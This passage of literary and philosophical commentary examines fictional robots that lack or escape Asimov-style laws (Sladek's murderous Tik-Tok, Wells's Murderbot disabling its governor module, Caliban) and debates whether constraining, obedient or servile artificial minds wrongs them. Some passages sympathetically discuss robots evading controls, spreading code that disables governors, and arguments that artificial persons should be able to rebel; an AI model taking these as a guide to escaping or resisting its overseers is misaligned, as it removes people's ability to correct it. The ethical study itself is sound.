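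Asimov seldom wrote about robots that ignore the laws. In "Sally", cars with positronic brains can hurt and kill people. In "Cal", a robot disregards the Three Laws because becoming a writer matters more to him. He acts out of ambition rather than the resentment Calvin expected. In most of Asimov's later stories nobody could test Calvin's prediction, because a brain without the laws does not work. Other writers had to make the constraint a separate part that could break, or imagine a different kind of brain.

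### A robot whose circuits do nothing

The hero of John Sladek's novel *Tik-Tok* (1983) is a robot household servant and house painter, named after the mechanical man in the Oz books. Owners in the novel work their robots until the machines collapse, and some rape them. The robots put up with this because of their "asimov circuits", which supposedly make them protect and serve people. Tik-Tok finds that he can do as he pleases. He secretly murders people, including children, and manipulates humans and robots into further bloodshed. He grows rich, partly through the privatisation of health care, and becomes Vice President of the United States.

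Tik-Tok kills for amusement, though his good reasons to hate people make the murders look like Calvin's prediction coming true. A robot that wanted revenge would probably go after the owners who had mistreated it and leave children alone. Mistreatment explains why Tik-Tok feels no loyalty to people, but not why he finds murder entertaining.

It also matters whether the circuits ever worked. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Tik-Tok's have failed, which would make him one faulty machine among many safe ones. Tik-Tok decides that the circuits are a collective delusion, or a kind of religion, and that people have tricked robots into believing in them. He can examine only his own case, so he may be wrong. If he is right, the novel contains evidence against Calvin, since the other robots have also suffered and have no circuits to stop them from rebelling, yet they keep working because they believe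 they must.

Tik-Tok gains insight and artistic talent along with his freedom. Asimov had already imagined Andrew Martin, a robot artist with all three laws intact, so a robot can become an artist without becoming a murderer.

Sladek was satirizing Asimov's mild picture of life with robots and the idea that anyone could wire such complicated moral principles into an intelligent being. He could have made the point about wiring just as well with a robot who found that his circuits did nothing and went back to painting houses, but that robot would have been a dull hero for a novel.

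### A guard that goes on guarding

The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security unit, or SecUnit, which is part machine and part living tissue and belongs to a company. It has hacked and disabled the governor module that controlled it and punished it for doing anything the company had not approved. It calls itself Murderbot, but it pretends to be an ordinary unit and spends as much time as it can watching serials.

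Its clients are scientists surveying a planet. When a huge native creature attacks one of them, Murderbot saves her. Later they discover that it is free and once killed fifty-seven people in an apparent malfunction. Most of them decide to trust it anyway, because it has been protecting them. A rival expedition from the company GrayCris is trying to kill them, and Murderbot is badly hurt while shielding their leader, Dr Mensah, from an explosion.

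For much of the novella, Murderbot's protection of its clients is weak evidence of good character. It has a selfish reason to keep them alive, since investigators looking into their deaths might discover its disabled module. Better evidence comes in *Exit Strategy* (2018), when GrayCris abducts Mensah, who already knows Murderbot's secret and has bought its contract so that it can live freely. Murderbot suspects a trap but goes to rescue her. When three hostile SecUnits arrive, it persuades her to escape and stays behind, intending to sacrifice itself.

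The governor module can't explain Murderbot's loyalty to Mensah, because it worked by punishment and Murderbot had switched it off before meeting her. In *Autonomous*, by contrast, Paladin's attachment programs made it hard to tell why she stayed with Eliasz.

The governor module also differs from the First Law in what it protects. It makes a SecUnit do what the company approves of, so everyone else's safety depends on the company. In *All Systems Red*, the SecUnits that slaughter another expedition are under somebody's command, and one of them fits Murderbot with an override module to bring it under the same command. Murderbot's own massacre also resulted from outside interference. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), it returns to the mining facility where the fifty-seven people died and learns that another mining operation had tried to sabotage the place with malware, which sent every SecUnit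 there berserk. The facility's ComfortUnits, unarmed robots built for sex, died trying to stop them. The massacre is therefore poor evidence of what a free SecUnit would choose.

So people in Wells's novels may be safer with a SecUnit that nobody can control. Later in *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot accepts another override module from an enemy. The module has no effect because a friendly, artificially intelligent spaceship has already disconnected the socket.

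### What Murderbot does with its freedom

When Mensah buys Murderbot's contract, she plans to take it home to Preservation, an independent world where it can legally live without a controller. Murderbot is grateful but does not want other people making its decisions, so it slips away on a cargo ship. In the next book it frees a ComfortUnit that has said it wants to be free. By the end of *Exit Strategy* Murderbot is back among Mensah's friends, who offer it shelter and a job. It is content to know that it has options, including doing nothing but watching serials.

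In *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), Murderbot lives on Preservation under a new kind of constraint, a promise to the station's security officers that it will not hack private systems. It keeps the promise while investigating a murder, even though hacking would make the work much easier. The officers give it more access as they come to trust it. A governor module would have spared everyone the uneasy period before that trust developed, but anyone who took control of the module could also have controlled Murderbot.

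In *System Collapse* (2023), Murderbot is free but has the equivalent of panic attacks and hallucinations, and it recognises that it needs treatment for trauma.

The television series *Murderbot* (2025), which Paul and Chris Weitz created for Apple, makes Murderbot's freedom both nobler and more frightening. In the fourth episode, an enemy SecUnit fits Murderbot with an override module. Murderbot warns the scientists that it will kill them unless they kill it first, and when they can't bring themselves to, it shoots itself. It survives. Two episodes later, a woman named Leebeebee, who does not appear in the novella, shoots one of the scientists in the knee and threatens the others. Murderbot walks in and immediately kills her. The scientists are horrified. Murderbot reflects that killing her had felt good and that the scientists had assumed it was becoming like them.

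Murderbot kills Leebeebee to protect people it cares about, so it isn't another Tik-Tok. But a robot under the First Law would at least have tried to disarm her. In the ninth episode, Murderbot admits to itself that these humans are its clients by choice as well as by contract. Everyone else's safety depends on whether it sees them as a threat to those clients.

In the last episode, the company deletes Murderbot's memory and installs a new governor module. The scientists recover the deleted data, and one of them finds its personality files by searching for episodes of its favourite serial.

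### Four New Laws

Roger MacBride Allen loosened the constraint instead of removing it. His authorised trilogy, which began with *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993), takes place in Asimov's universe, and his introduction says that he devised its New Laws in discussion with Asimov. In the story, a roboticist named Fredda Leving designs them because she wants robots to be partners to human beings and not slaves. There are four:

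1. The First Law keeps the injury clause and drops the inaction clause, as the engineers did for Nestor 10 in "Little Lost Robot".
2. The Second Law requires a robot to cooperate with people, where Asimov's required it to obey them. If a stranger tells it to crawl across the street for no reason, it can presumably refuse.
3. The Third Law still requires a robot to protect itself, but no longer yields to the Second. The two men who ordered Andrew Martin to take himself apart would have had to find another way to amuse themselves.
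4. The Fourth Law, which has no counterpart in Asimov, tells a robot to do whatever it likes, as long as this does not conflict with the other three.

The Fourth Law sounds like a joke, since few people need to be told to do as they like. How much freedom it gives a robot depends on the Second Law, which outranks it and requires cooperation. If cooperating means helping with every reasonable request, a robot in a large family could have no time left for itself.

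When Leving removed the duty to rescue people, she may also have removed the permission to do so in dangerous cases. Suppose a New Law robot sees a child in a burning house and badly wants to save her. The First Law no longer requires a rescue, the Third requires the robot to stay out of the fire, and its wish to help comes under the Fourth. If the laws are strictly ranked, the robot has to let her burn. A robot that weighed the laws as Speedy did might still go in if the fire was small and the wish was strong.

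### A robot with no laws at all

Leving's New Law robots live alongside ordinary Three Law robots and one experimental robot, Caliban, who has no laws. The SF Encyclopedia describes Caliban as having complete free will and developing his own sense of ethics. The third novel, *Utopia* (1996), involves all three kinds of robot in the same emergency.

The government of Inferno plans to repair the planet's ecology by using a comet impact to dig a channel for a new sea. The comet will land almost on top of Valhalla, the New Law robots' city, so they have to leave. Simcor Beddle, who wants to be rid of them, sets out to bomb the city before they have all left. Somebody kills his robots, takes him prisoner and leaves a demand for money and an end to the comet plan.

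The kidnapper is Prospero, a New Law robot. He holds Beddle in Valhalla with the bomb arranged so that Beddle will set it off if he tries to leave. If he stays, the comet will kill him, so Prospero need not kill him directly. The loophole resembles the falling weight that worried Calvin, but the robot she imagined formed its intention only after letting go. Prospero intends the death from the start, which the injury clause should have prevented, so he must have persuaded himself that the killer would be the comet, or Beddle himself.

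The Three Law robots do badly too. Kaelor kills himself during an attempt to extract data about the comet from his memory, because releasing it might harm people. Unit Dee manages the planet's ecology and has to steer the comet. She can work only because people have told her that the project is a simulation with no human beings in it. When Beddle vanishes, the First Law drives the governor's robot, Donald, to tell Unit Dee the truth, and she shuts down with the comet on its way.

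Caliban, a robot that nothing prevents from harming people, works out where Beddle is and flies to Valhalla. He can save only Beddle or Prospero, so he kills Prospero. He has also sent word that the situation is under control. Dee, a robot that cannot harm people, wakes up and asks the governor whether he believes Caliban's message. When the governor says yes, she relies on Caliban's word and finds she can go on steering.

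Of the three kinds of robot, Caliban, who has no laws, behaves best, and his example is the trilogy's most direct answer to Calvin. But his decision is not as clearly right as the happy ending suggests. Prospero was fighting Beddle, who had set out to destroy the New Law robots, and Caliban killed Prospero to save Beddle. His own ethics led him to put the human first, as the First Law would have required. If he had decided that Beddle deserved to be killed by the comet, the people of Inferno would have drawn a very different lesson about robots without laws.

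### Laws from a single company

Leving could design new laws because she was free to build a new kind of robot. Nobody has that freedom in Cory Doctorow's "I, Robot", which describes the police state that would be necessary if the law allowed only one kind of robot and only one company to make it. Doctorow (2005) explained in *Cory's latest short story* that he had planned a series of stories with the same titles as famous science fiction stories, to "pick apart the totalitarian assumptions" behind some of them. He got the idea after Ray Bradbury complained that Michael Moore had borrowed the title of *Fahrenheit 451* for a film.

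The First Law reassures people only if every robot they meet has it, so the state must stop anyone from building or importing a robot without it. That means watching workshops, borders and engineers. Even in Asimov's later stories, where robot brains don't work without the laws, the police would have to watch for a rival developing the theory of robot brains from scratch.

Doctorow's hero, the detective Arturo Icaza de Arana-Goldberg, works for this state. According to Tangent Online's *Infinite Matrix, February 15, 2005*, he is too busy policing the streets to spy on his twelve-year-old daughter, Ada, who is skipping school, so he sends a robot to follow her. Something mysteriously disables it. The Three Laws don't forbid spying on a child, and a robot is well suited to informing on people because it must answer its owner's questions.

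The story also includes a robot from a more advanced civilisation. In a passage that Doctorow (2005) quoted in *i robot for palm*, technicians are taking the captured robot apart. It greets them politely through a speaker in a weapon, tells them that their three laws do not bind it, and adds, "I choose not to harm humans out of my own sense of morality."

Like Ripley when Bishop tells her in *Aliens* that he can't harm anyone, the technicians have only the robot's word, and a prisoner has every reason to sound friendly. Still, a liar would probably have claimed to have the laws, since that is what these technicians would most like to hear. The robot also claims less than Bishop does, saying only that it has decided not to harm people.

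### A rowboat that believes in Asimov

Doctorow did not object to the laws when nobody imposed them. *I, Row-Boat* (Doctorow, 2006), published in the online magazine *Flurb* and collected in *Overclocked* (2007), is about an intelligent boat named Robbie, who shares his name with Asimov's robot nursemaid. Robbie is an Asimovist. The SF Encyclopedia describes Asimovism as a religion or ethos whose followers freely choose to live by the Three Laws. They include robots, animals that technology has made intelligent, and people who have copied their minds into computers. Asimov thought that people would ideally live by the laws, as these copied people try to do.

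Robbie is devout. *Cory's "I, Row-Boat" live on Flurb* (Doctorow, 2006) quotes a scene in which a passenger asks him whether he is sentient. He replies that he is, and at her service, "Asimov be blessed". His cameras catch her rolling her eyes, which hurts his feelings.

Tik-Tok also called the laws a religion, but he meant that people had tricked robots into believing in them. Robbie knows that he could stop believing, so his good conduct is more to his credit but less dependable. If two bullies ordered an Asimovist to take himself apart, he could decide that his faith did not require him to obey, a protection that Andrew Martin lacked. The same freedom could one day lead him to decide that his faith allowed him to harm the bullies.

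Robbie's crisis of faith begins when a coral reef wakes up, swears at him and claims the water around it as its territory. The laws are little help because they set out what he owes to human beings, and the reef is not one. Even his passenger is hard to classify. He knows her body as Janet and has to remind himself that she is whoever is currently using it. Asimov's robots got their definition of a human being from their makers, or at least started from it, but Robbie has to work out for himself whom his religion tells him to serve.

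### Protection for everything sentient

Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin wrote three authorised sequels to Asimov's Foundation novels after his death. In these books, Daneel and other robots who look human secretly run the Galactic Empire under the Zeroth Law. Other robots reject that law as a heresy and keep to the original three, which they call Calvinian, after Susan Calvin. These robots disagree about how to follow the First Law. Some stress its injury clause and want to stay out of politics, in case they hurt someone by accident. Others stress its inaction clause and want to rule openly as dictators, to save people from every war and disaster.

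A small group of robots goes further than Daneel and argues that the Zeroth Law implies a higher one, the Minus One Law. This law forbids a robot to harm sentience, or to let it come to harm by failing to act. They think it indefensible that Daneel sacrifices robots and intelligent aliens for humanity's benefit. Asimov had already written a similar rule into the Foundation series, where Gaia, a planet with a single collective mind, may not harm life or allow it to come to harm.

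The Minus One Law would close some loopholes. The Solarians' trick with accents would fail, because a foreigner who feels pain is sentient however he speaks. The supercomputer Prime Intellect could not have destroyed alien life to keep humans safe. The law would also protect robots from one another and from themselves, whether or not they count as human.

But the new law also keeps the inaction clause, which caused so much trouble when it covered only people. If deer are sentient, a robot that watches a wolf kill one has allowed a sentient being to come to harm, but if it stops the wolf, the wolf starves. Robert Sheckley's watchbirds caused a famine by protecting every living organism. "Sentience" is also as abstract as "humanity", so Daneel would find harm even harder to measure. The law would force him to consider harm to aliens and robots, but he might still sacrifice them if he thought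 it worthwhile. In the novels, none of these rival doctrines replaces his.

Another robot in the sequels, Lodovik Trema, loses all Three Laws when a simulation of the French philosopher Voltaire infects his brain. He comes to believe that humanity should be free to choose its own future, and he opposes Daneel, who has been choosing it for them. He does not turn on people, which seems to count against Calvin. But this is not a clean test, because the simulation may have given Trema some of its own opinions while removing the laws, and Voltaire spent much of his life arguing for freedom of thought.

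### What the authors had to assume

Each of these writers had to give the freed robot something to want. Tik-Tok wants wealth, power and the pleasure of hurting people, so people are either useful to him or in his way. Murderbot wants to be left alone with its serials, which harms nobody. If Wells had made it ambitious, it would have had far more reasons to break its promises. Calvin's prediction leaves out the possibility that a robot without resentment could still be dangerous if it wanted something badly enough, as Cal wanted to write.

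The writers also had to decide who the robot meets. Tik-Tok knows human beings mainly as owners. Murderbot meets Mensah, who trusts it after learning its worst secret, and by the time of *Utopia* the governor of Inferno is willing to take Caliban's word. Murderbot and Caliban may have become decent partly because somebody treated them decently. Most of the SecUnits in Wells's novels are unlikely to be treated that way, because they have owners like GrayCris.

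All these stories follow one robot or a few, but a manufacturer would have to think about every robot it had sold. If 999 of every 1,000 freed SecUnits turned out like Murderbot and one like Tik-Tok, a company that freed 100,000 would release 100 murderers. A working First Law would have stopped all 100, but it would also have constrained 99,900 robots that did not need it.

Wells has begun to tell a story on this scale. In *Platform Decay* (2026), another free SecUnit, Three, admits that it has been giving the code that disables governor modules to every SecUnit it can find, which greatly annoys Murderbot.

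## Is it wrong to make a mind that cannot refuse?

The robots in these stories may be unable to harm people, required to obey them, or made to love one of them. Most of the stories do not separate these three constraints, but each can occur without the other two. Roger MacBride Allen's New Law robots cannot injure anyone but do not have to take orders. A SecUnit with a working governor module has to do what its company approves of, even if that means killing. The imprinting in *A.I.* makes David love Monica without making him obedient.

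If the robot has moral standing, each constraint might wrong it, but not for the same reasons or to the same degree.

### A mind that cannot do harm

A woman who could not bring herself to murder anyone would have little to complain about, and her parents probably hoped she would turn out that way. A robot built with the same inability loses only an option that no decent being would want. Susan Calvin's comparison between a robot and a very good man is most convincing in this case.

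Asimov's injury clause goes further, because it also rules out self-defence. Someone with a firm conscience may still break an attacker's arm, and few people would think less of her. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that nobody should make a person who can't fight back. He counts any being with moral standing like a human's as a person, and calls an artificial person "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests. A safe person could not rebel against oppression, and he thinks every person should be able to, violently if the oppression is bad enough.

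But "human interests" covers much more than broken arms. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a sixty-year-old who graduated from his university in the 1980s and has cleaned its student cafeteria ever since. Cam reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot that chose such a life would have plenty of self-respect, but it would not be safe in Schwitzgebel's sense, because it would refuse to give up its motorcycle to someone who merely wanted it.

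A robot that could not injure people but did not have to obey them could also keep its motorcycle. It could leave a bad job, or walk out on a cruel owner as Annie walked out on Doug. Human pacifists give up violence even in self-defence, and few people conclude that they lack self-respect. The comparison is imperfect, because a pacifist locked in a cellar can change his mind and fight back, while the robot can't. But its makers could reduce that danger by protecting the robot, as George Martin's law tried to protect Andrew, without giving it the ability to kill.

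The inaction clause is harder to defend. Schwitzgebel considers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. The soldier is admirable if he does it to save a child's life, but he has made a mistake about what his own life is worth if he does it to save the child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5 per cent risk of death. A robot that followed Asimov's ranking strictly would have to sacrifice itself in both of the last two cases, and in the 5 per cent case about twenty robots would die for each human life they saved.

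### A mind that has to obey

Having to obey restricts a robot more than a ban on harm does, because an order can be about anything. Anderson (2008), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, uses "The Bicentennial Man" to argue that the Three Laws are a bad ethics for machines, whether or not the machines have moral standing. If Andrew has moral standing, it is wrong to force him to live as a slave. If he has none, Anderson still objects, drawing on Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". By this reasoning, the two men who order Andrew to take himself apart risk becoming crueler to people.

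Kant's argument depends on how people react, so it protects some robots better than others. The philosopher Steve Petersen points out that a laundry robot might look like a large laundry bin, and using one would hardly teach anyone to bully people. The argument would then protect Andrew more than a bin-shaped robot with the same mind. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, also distinguishes shooting a dog from letting it fetch. That is a fair defence of giving robots work they enjoy, but the Second Law also lets strangers order Andrew to take himself apart, which is more like shooting the dog.

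The science fiction writer John C. Wright doubts that a robot like Andrew is possible. In an essay on *I, Robot*, he claims that "no one can obey an order he cannot disobey". A pack of cards, for example, does not obey the dealer who shuffles it. A mind that ranks human safety above its own is making a moral judgement, and Wright thinks a being can judge only if it is free to judge badly, so a machine that is like a man can't be harmless.

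This is right if obeying means choosing to comply. But a mind could fully understand an order and still be unable to refuse it. A man with a severe compulsion to wash his hands knows what he is doing, may hate it, and plans his day so that he is always near a sink. Asimov's robots similarly cannot decide whether to obey, but they have to work out how, and they often do so ingeniously.

Wright also asks why a robot would not read its own blueprints and remove whatever makes it obey. If it would never want to, he says, it does not need that part. He concludes that the whole idea is absurd. But a robot that serves because it wants to is at least conceivable, and most of the philosophical argument has been about whether it is permissible to build one.

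### The robot that loves laundry

Philosophers use the term "willing servitude" for service by a being designed to want to serve. Petersen defends it. He agrees that slavery is wrong whatever the slave is made of, but he takes slavery to involve work against one's will. He imagines a robot built to want to wash clothes, which gets the kind of pleasure from the smell of clean laundry that people get from a good meal or a baby's smile. Retrievers are a milder example, since people bred them to enjoy fetching and it would be unkind to stop them.

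Petersen's defence applies only if the robot has these desires from the start. He thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected, so his defence does not cover what the humanoids did to Sledge, or Doug's habit of turning Annie's desire up and down.

In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes people of flesh or metal at the press of a button. One button combines a couple's DNA and grows their baby in an artificial womb. The method is strange, but the result is an ordinary child. Another button makes a robot with much the same interests as that child, and Petersen doesn't see how the material could matter. Later buttons make people who dislike tobacco, love mathematics or long to cure cancer. The next makes someone who likes nothing better than making others happy, and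 the final one makes someone who loves doing laundry. Anyone who objects to the laundry button has to say where in the row the buttons became wrong, and why.

Petersen disputes one natural answer, which is that the later buttons make people who are less free. In Petersen's argument, natural selection might, over hundreds of millions of years, produce people with an inborn passion for art or science, and nobody would call them less free than we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of these people today. It would be odd if the copy lacked freedom, since the two would be identical down to the last molecule.

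Another answer comes from Kant, who forbade using anyone merely as a means. Petersen stresses the word "merely". He uses his readers to win philosophical glory and tenure, and they use him for entertainment or for the pleasure of proving him wrong. Nobody is wronged, because everyone is also pursuing their own ends. The same is true of a robot that wants to wash shirts and a family that wants them clean.

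The family would have duties in return. Petersen says that if everybody took up nudism and the laundry ran out, people would owe it to the robot to dirty some clothes for it to wash. If the robot reflected on its life and lost interest in laundry, they would have to let it stop, since making it continue would be slavery. So even a leading defender of robot servants does not defend the Second Law, which would make the robot continue regardless of what it wanted.

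### Autonomy and self-respect

The philosopher Mark Walker had raised an objection in 2006, using an imaginary robot nanny called the Mary Poppins 3000. The manufacturer designs each one to be satisfied only when looking after one customer's children, so it hurries from the factory to their house and begs for the chance. Walker calls it a "happy slave" because its makers have deprived it of the ability to choose and carry out a plan for its own life. Petersen answers that nobody chooses the desires they start with. If the nanny is a person, it can reflect on its desires and might reason its way out of them, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating.

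Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, makes Walker's complaint more precise. He imagines servants who are happy, as clever as people, free to leave whenever they like and never asked to do anything immoral, but who want nothing except to serve. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. It hardly governs its own life if it has to check what somebody else wants before it can want anything. Bales compares it to a wife in a 1973 article by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and makes love whenever he is in the mood.

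Petersen's laundry robot escapes this comparison, because it likes clean clothes for their own sake and would presumably be sorry if its owner preferred them dirty. Bales also objects that designers choose a robot's desires to suit themselves and fix them so deeply that it will never give them up, which is true of the laundry robot too. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises a relaxed student named Beth to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two women now think alike, but only Ann's dedication seems to be her own. If it matters how someone acquired a desire, an exact copy of a free person might not be free.

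Petersen could rightly reply that Beth had other wishes for the dean to override, while the robot had none. But Bales thinks designers can show disrespect without overriding any wishes, by shaping a whole mind to suit their own convenience. He doesn't object to design as such. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had created him, and suspects that a maker can preserve a created being's autonomy by choosing its goals for the sake of its own flourishing.

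Pruss (2026) is stricter. He argues that making a person for any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for them to live their own free life. This seems to condemn too much, since couples have children to carry on a family or to give a first child company. Pruss could say that such parents only hope, while the designer of a digital person decides its basic purposes in life. But then the wrong lies in how much the designer controls, and a designer who left a robot's purposes open would do little more than parents do.

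Schwitzgebel is concerned with self-respect. His main example is Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), whose makers designed her to devote herself to a child. She serves a girl named Josie and ends up in a junkyard, thinking contentedly about her years of service. Her existence makes nobody in the novel unhappy, but Schwitzgebel still calls her creation a "beautiful, pleasant atrocity" because she can't see that she matters as much as Josie does. He pairs her with a cow in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980) that recommends parts of its body to the diners, then goes off to shoot itself.

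He also asks his readers to imagine seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, all of whom deserve respect. If you then notice that one of them is you, it would be strange to decide that you alone deserve none. In 2020 he and the philosopher Mara Garza drew on this idea to propose that designers should give an artificial being with human moral standing a proper appreciation of its own value. They also wanted it to have something like a long childhood, in which it could try out other values before settling into work as a dishwasher.

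A defender of Klara might say that she knows her own worth and prefers to devote her life to Josie anyway, as some parents do for a child. But most parents, though they would risk their lives to save a child, would refuse to die just to make the child's life slightly better. Schwitzgebel believes that Klara would gladly do so. His argument has little force for a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, because a world full of Klaras would contain plenty of pleasure. He accepts that he and the utilitarian will probably have to disagree.

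### Who is the victim?

Petersen argues that even if a life of laundry is poorer than a life of sculpture, a maker who presses the laundry button can't have wronged the laundry robot, because the sculptor's button would have produced somebody else. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, and Petersen illustrates it with "Rumpelstiltskin". If the miller's daughter had not promised away her first child, she would never have married the king, and that child would never have existed. As long as the child prefers life with Rumpelstiltskin to no life at all, the promise seems to have harmed nobody. Petersen admits that this is hard to believe.

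He grants that a maker who can press only one button should press the one that creates the sculptor. But a maker who presses both still creates the sculptor and adds a contented laundry worker to the world. If adding the worker is wrong because better lives are possible, then the birth of any dolphin is also regrettable, since a dolphin's pleasures are even simpler.

Bales replies that people can wrong someone without making her worse off. He imagines a husband who changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is away from the restaurant table. He also cites a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child would not otherwise exist and may prefer this life to none, yet the couple act very badly. Schwitzgebel adds a case in which a couple give a child nine happy years and then kill it painlessly because they would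 rather spend the money on something else.

These cases show that a maker can't excuse everything by saying that the victim would not otherwise exist. They are less useful for judging the laundry robot's case, because their victims have wishes that somebody thwarts. The enslaved child wants to leave, and the nine-year-old wants to turn ten. The laundry robot gets what it wants every day. If its maker has wronged it, the wrong must lie in choosing its wants for the maker's benefit, and examples of reluctant victims can't show whether that is wrong.

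### A mind that has to love

Someone who loves a person will sometimes go against their wishes, as a mother does when she makes her son eat his vegetables. Bales's objection to second-hand desires is therefore weaker for a robot that has to love than for one that has to obey. Petersen (2017) argues in *Is it good for them too?* that designing a robot to serve people sexually may even be very good for the robot.

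But a robot that loves one person, unlike one that loves doing laundry, depends for its happiness on someone who can leave. Petersen accepts that it is wrong to design somebody for a predictably miserable life. Lasting devotion to a single person comes close to that, because the person may lose interest and will probably die first. By this standard, Hobby's company wronged David by giving him a love that nothing could end, even if making a robot that loves is not wrong in itself. The company could have let his love fade over the years, as human grief usually does, but that would have made him a less impressive product.

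### Andrew, Freya and Paladin

Under both Petersen's defence and the autonomy objection, it is wrong to make Andrew serve after he asks for his freedom. Petersen would see no harm in letting him carve, which he enjoys. But once Andrew is no longer a willing servant, the Second Law makes him a slave by Petersen's own definition. Bales's worry about borrowed desires hardly applies to Andrew, who wants to write history and become a man, but Bales would object to the coercion as much as Petersen does. They would disagree about the robot the manufacturer was trying to make, which Petersen could allow but Bales could not. With more precise pathways, Andrew might have been that robot, polishing the Martins' silver all his life and wanting nothing else.

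Freya, who was copied from the robot Rhea, is a harder case. If Rhea already had wishes of her own when her makers began conditioning her to serve, they did to her exactly what Petersen condemns. But Freya woke up with the desire to serve already in place, so there was no earlier Freya to override. On Petersen's defence, it would then be wrong to make Rhea but permissible to make Freya, though the same conditioning shaped them both. Bales avoids this odd result because he considers where a desire came from, and copying a desire does not change its origin. His view is more convincing in Freya's case.

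Petersen's willingness to provide dirty clothes also causes a problem in Freya's case, because the equivalent would be to give her a human lover, whose existence could end every robot's freedom.

Petersen thinks nobody can own a person, so he would object to the years of service Paladin owes for the cost of making her. He suggests that people could pay for a robot's creation as they pay an obstetrician, without gaining any rights over the robot. He also thinks it is wrong to engineer persons who want to kill, which would matter if Paladin's designers gave her a taste for military work. But he could accept her attachment to Eliasz, because her makers built loyalty into her from the start and she can now reconsider it.

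Bales would still blame Paladin's makers for planting loyalty in her for their own purposes. His objection to her present life is weaker, because it rests partly on the idea that a servant can never give up the desires its makers gave it. If she can use her access to her programs to switch off the attachment but leaves it running, she has more control over her love than most people have over theirs. The two views therefore disagree mainly about how she was made, rather than how she lives now.

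### Would it be better not to build one?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid the problem by not building robots that an owner could wrong. In the chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that people own robots completely and decide their goals, and that a robot should extend its owner's abilities. She says that treating robots as human further dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility.

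Schwitzgebel thinks one acceptable way to make a perfectly safe machine is to leave out whatever would give it moral standing, but if makers can't tell whether they have left it out, they shouldn't build the machine. Anderson would start with a program that only advises people about ethical dilemmas, since nobody would have to settle its moral standing first. Bales points out that we don't understand well what gives a being moral standing, which makes it hard to be sure of leaving it out. In Asimov's story, the manufacturer made Andrew without trying to make a person.

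Some recent work asks the same question about real artificial intelligence. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of this work, credits Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) with identifying a structural tension between keeping people safe from AI systems and treating those systems well. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting a system's behaviour could harm it, if it has welfare at all. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) finds a similar tension, and warns that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating systems that deserve moral consideration. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that there are tensions but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people.

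How far each side is right may depend on the constraint. A decent mind would lose very little from a ban on murder, so that kind of safety need not conflict with its interests. But it could lose everything if it had to accept any order or any change to its own wishes. There would be no conflict if a system's wishes never clashed with ours, but in 2026 Long told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was not predicting this.

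The preprint *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes that people keep conscious machines as property for a transitional period, with welfare protections. George's law in "The Bicentennial Man" did much the same for ordinary robots. It would have protected a robot that was content to serve, but protection from harm would not be enough for one that wanted to stop, as Andrew did.

### What can an invented case prove?

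In each of these cases, the writer decides what the robots feel. Petersen tells his readers that his robot loves doing laundry, so nobody can discover that it is actually unhappy.

An invented case can still test a principle. Suppose a reader thinks servitude is wrong only because servants hate it. Klara doesn't hate it, so the reader has to accept what her makers did or change the principle. If the reader accepts the making of Klara but is disgusted by Adams's cow, they have to explain the difference. (Petersen, who defends the laundry robot, thinks making the cow would probably be wrong.) Klara and the cow don't have to be possible, because the test is whether the reader's beliefs are consistent.

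An example can also horrify readers for reasons other than servitude. Bales begins with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), whose rulers show flowers to babies of the servile Delta caste and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and not neglect their work. Readers are horrified, but possibly by the shocks, and Bales admits that the example does not isolate servitude. *Annie Bot* has the same limitation, because readers learn a great deal about Doug from the week in a closet but not much about a contented servant with a kind owner.

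In a chapter for a 2026 collection of debates on the ethics of artificial intelligence, Conitzer reverses the roles by inventing a memoir by a human whose people serve ants. The humans do their tasks well and enjoy being busy. When the ants begin dying in large numbers, the humans are not especially troubled and go on with their work. A reader who pities these humans has a reason to hesitate before making a robot that lives as they do. The memoir also gives a reason to worry about the ants, since a servant can want to do every task well without caring what happens to those it serves.

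Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such reactions. Petersen sometimes still feels that there is something "fishy" about his own conclusion. He compares this feeling to the fear of crossing a transparent bridge known to be safe, and adds that gut reactions to beings unlike ourselves have a terrible record. Bales replies that instinctive sympathy has also helped bring about many moral reforms. Both are right about the history, so a strong reaction to Klara is a reason to look for an argument but can't replace one.

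Reactions to a story are not evidence about what a real robot would feel, because the author decides what the character feels. Schwitzgebel admires Ishiguro for writing Klara with no desire for independence. Ishiguro could easily have given her a single resentful thought in the junkyard, and Petersen's defence would then not have applied to her. The owner of a real Klara could not learn what she felt from her cheerfulness, just as Susan Calvin could not learn the truth from Herbie's flattery.
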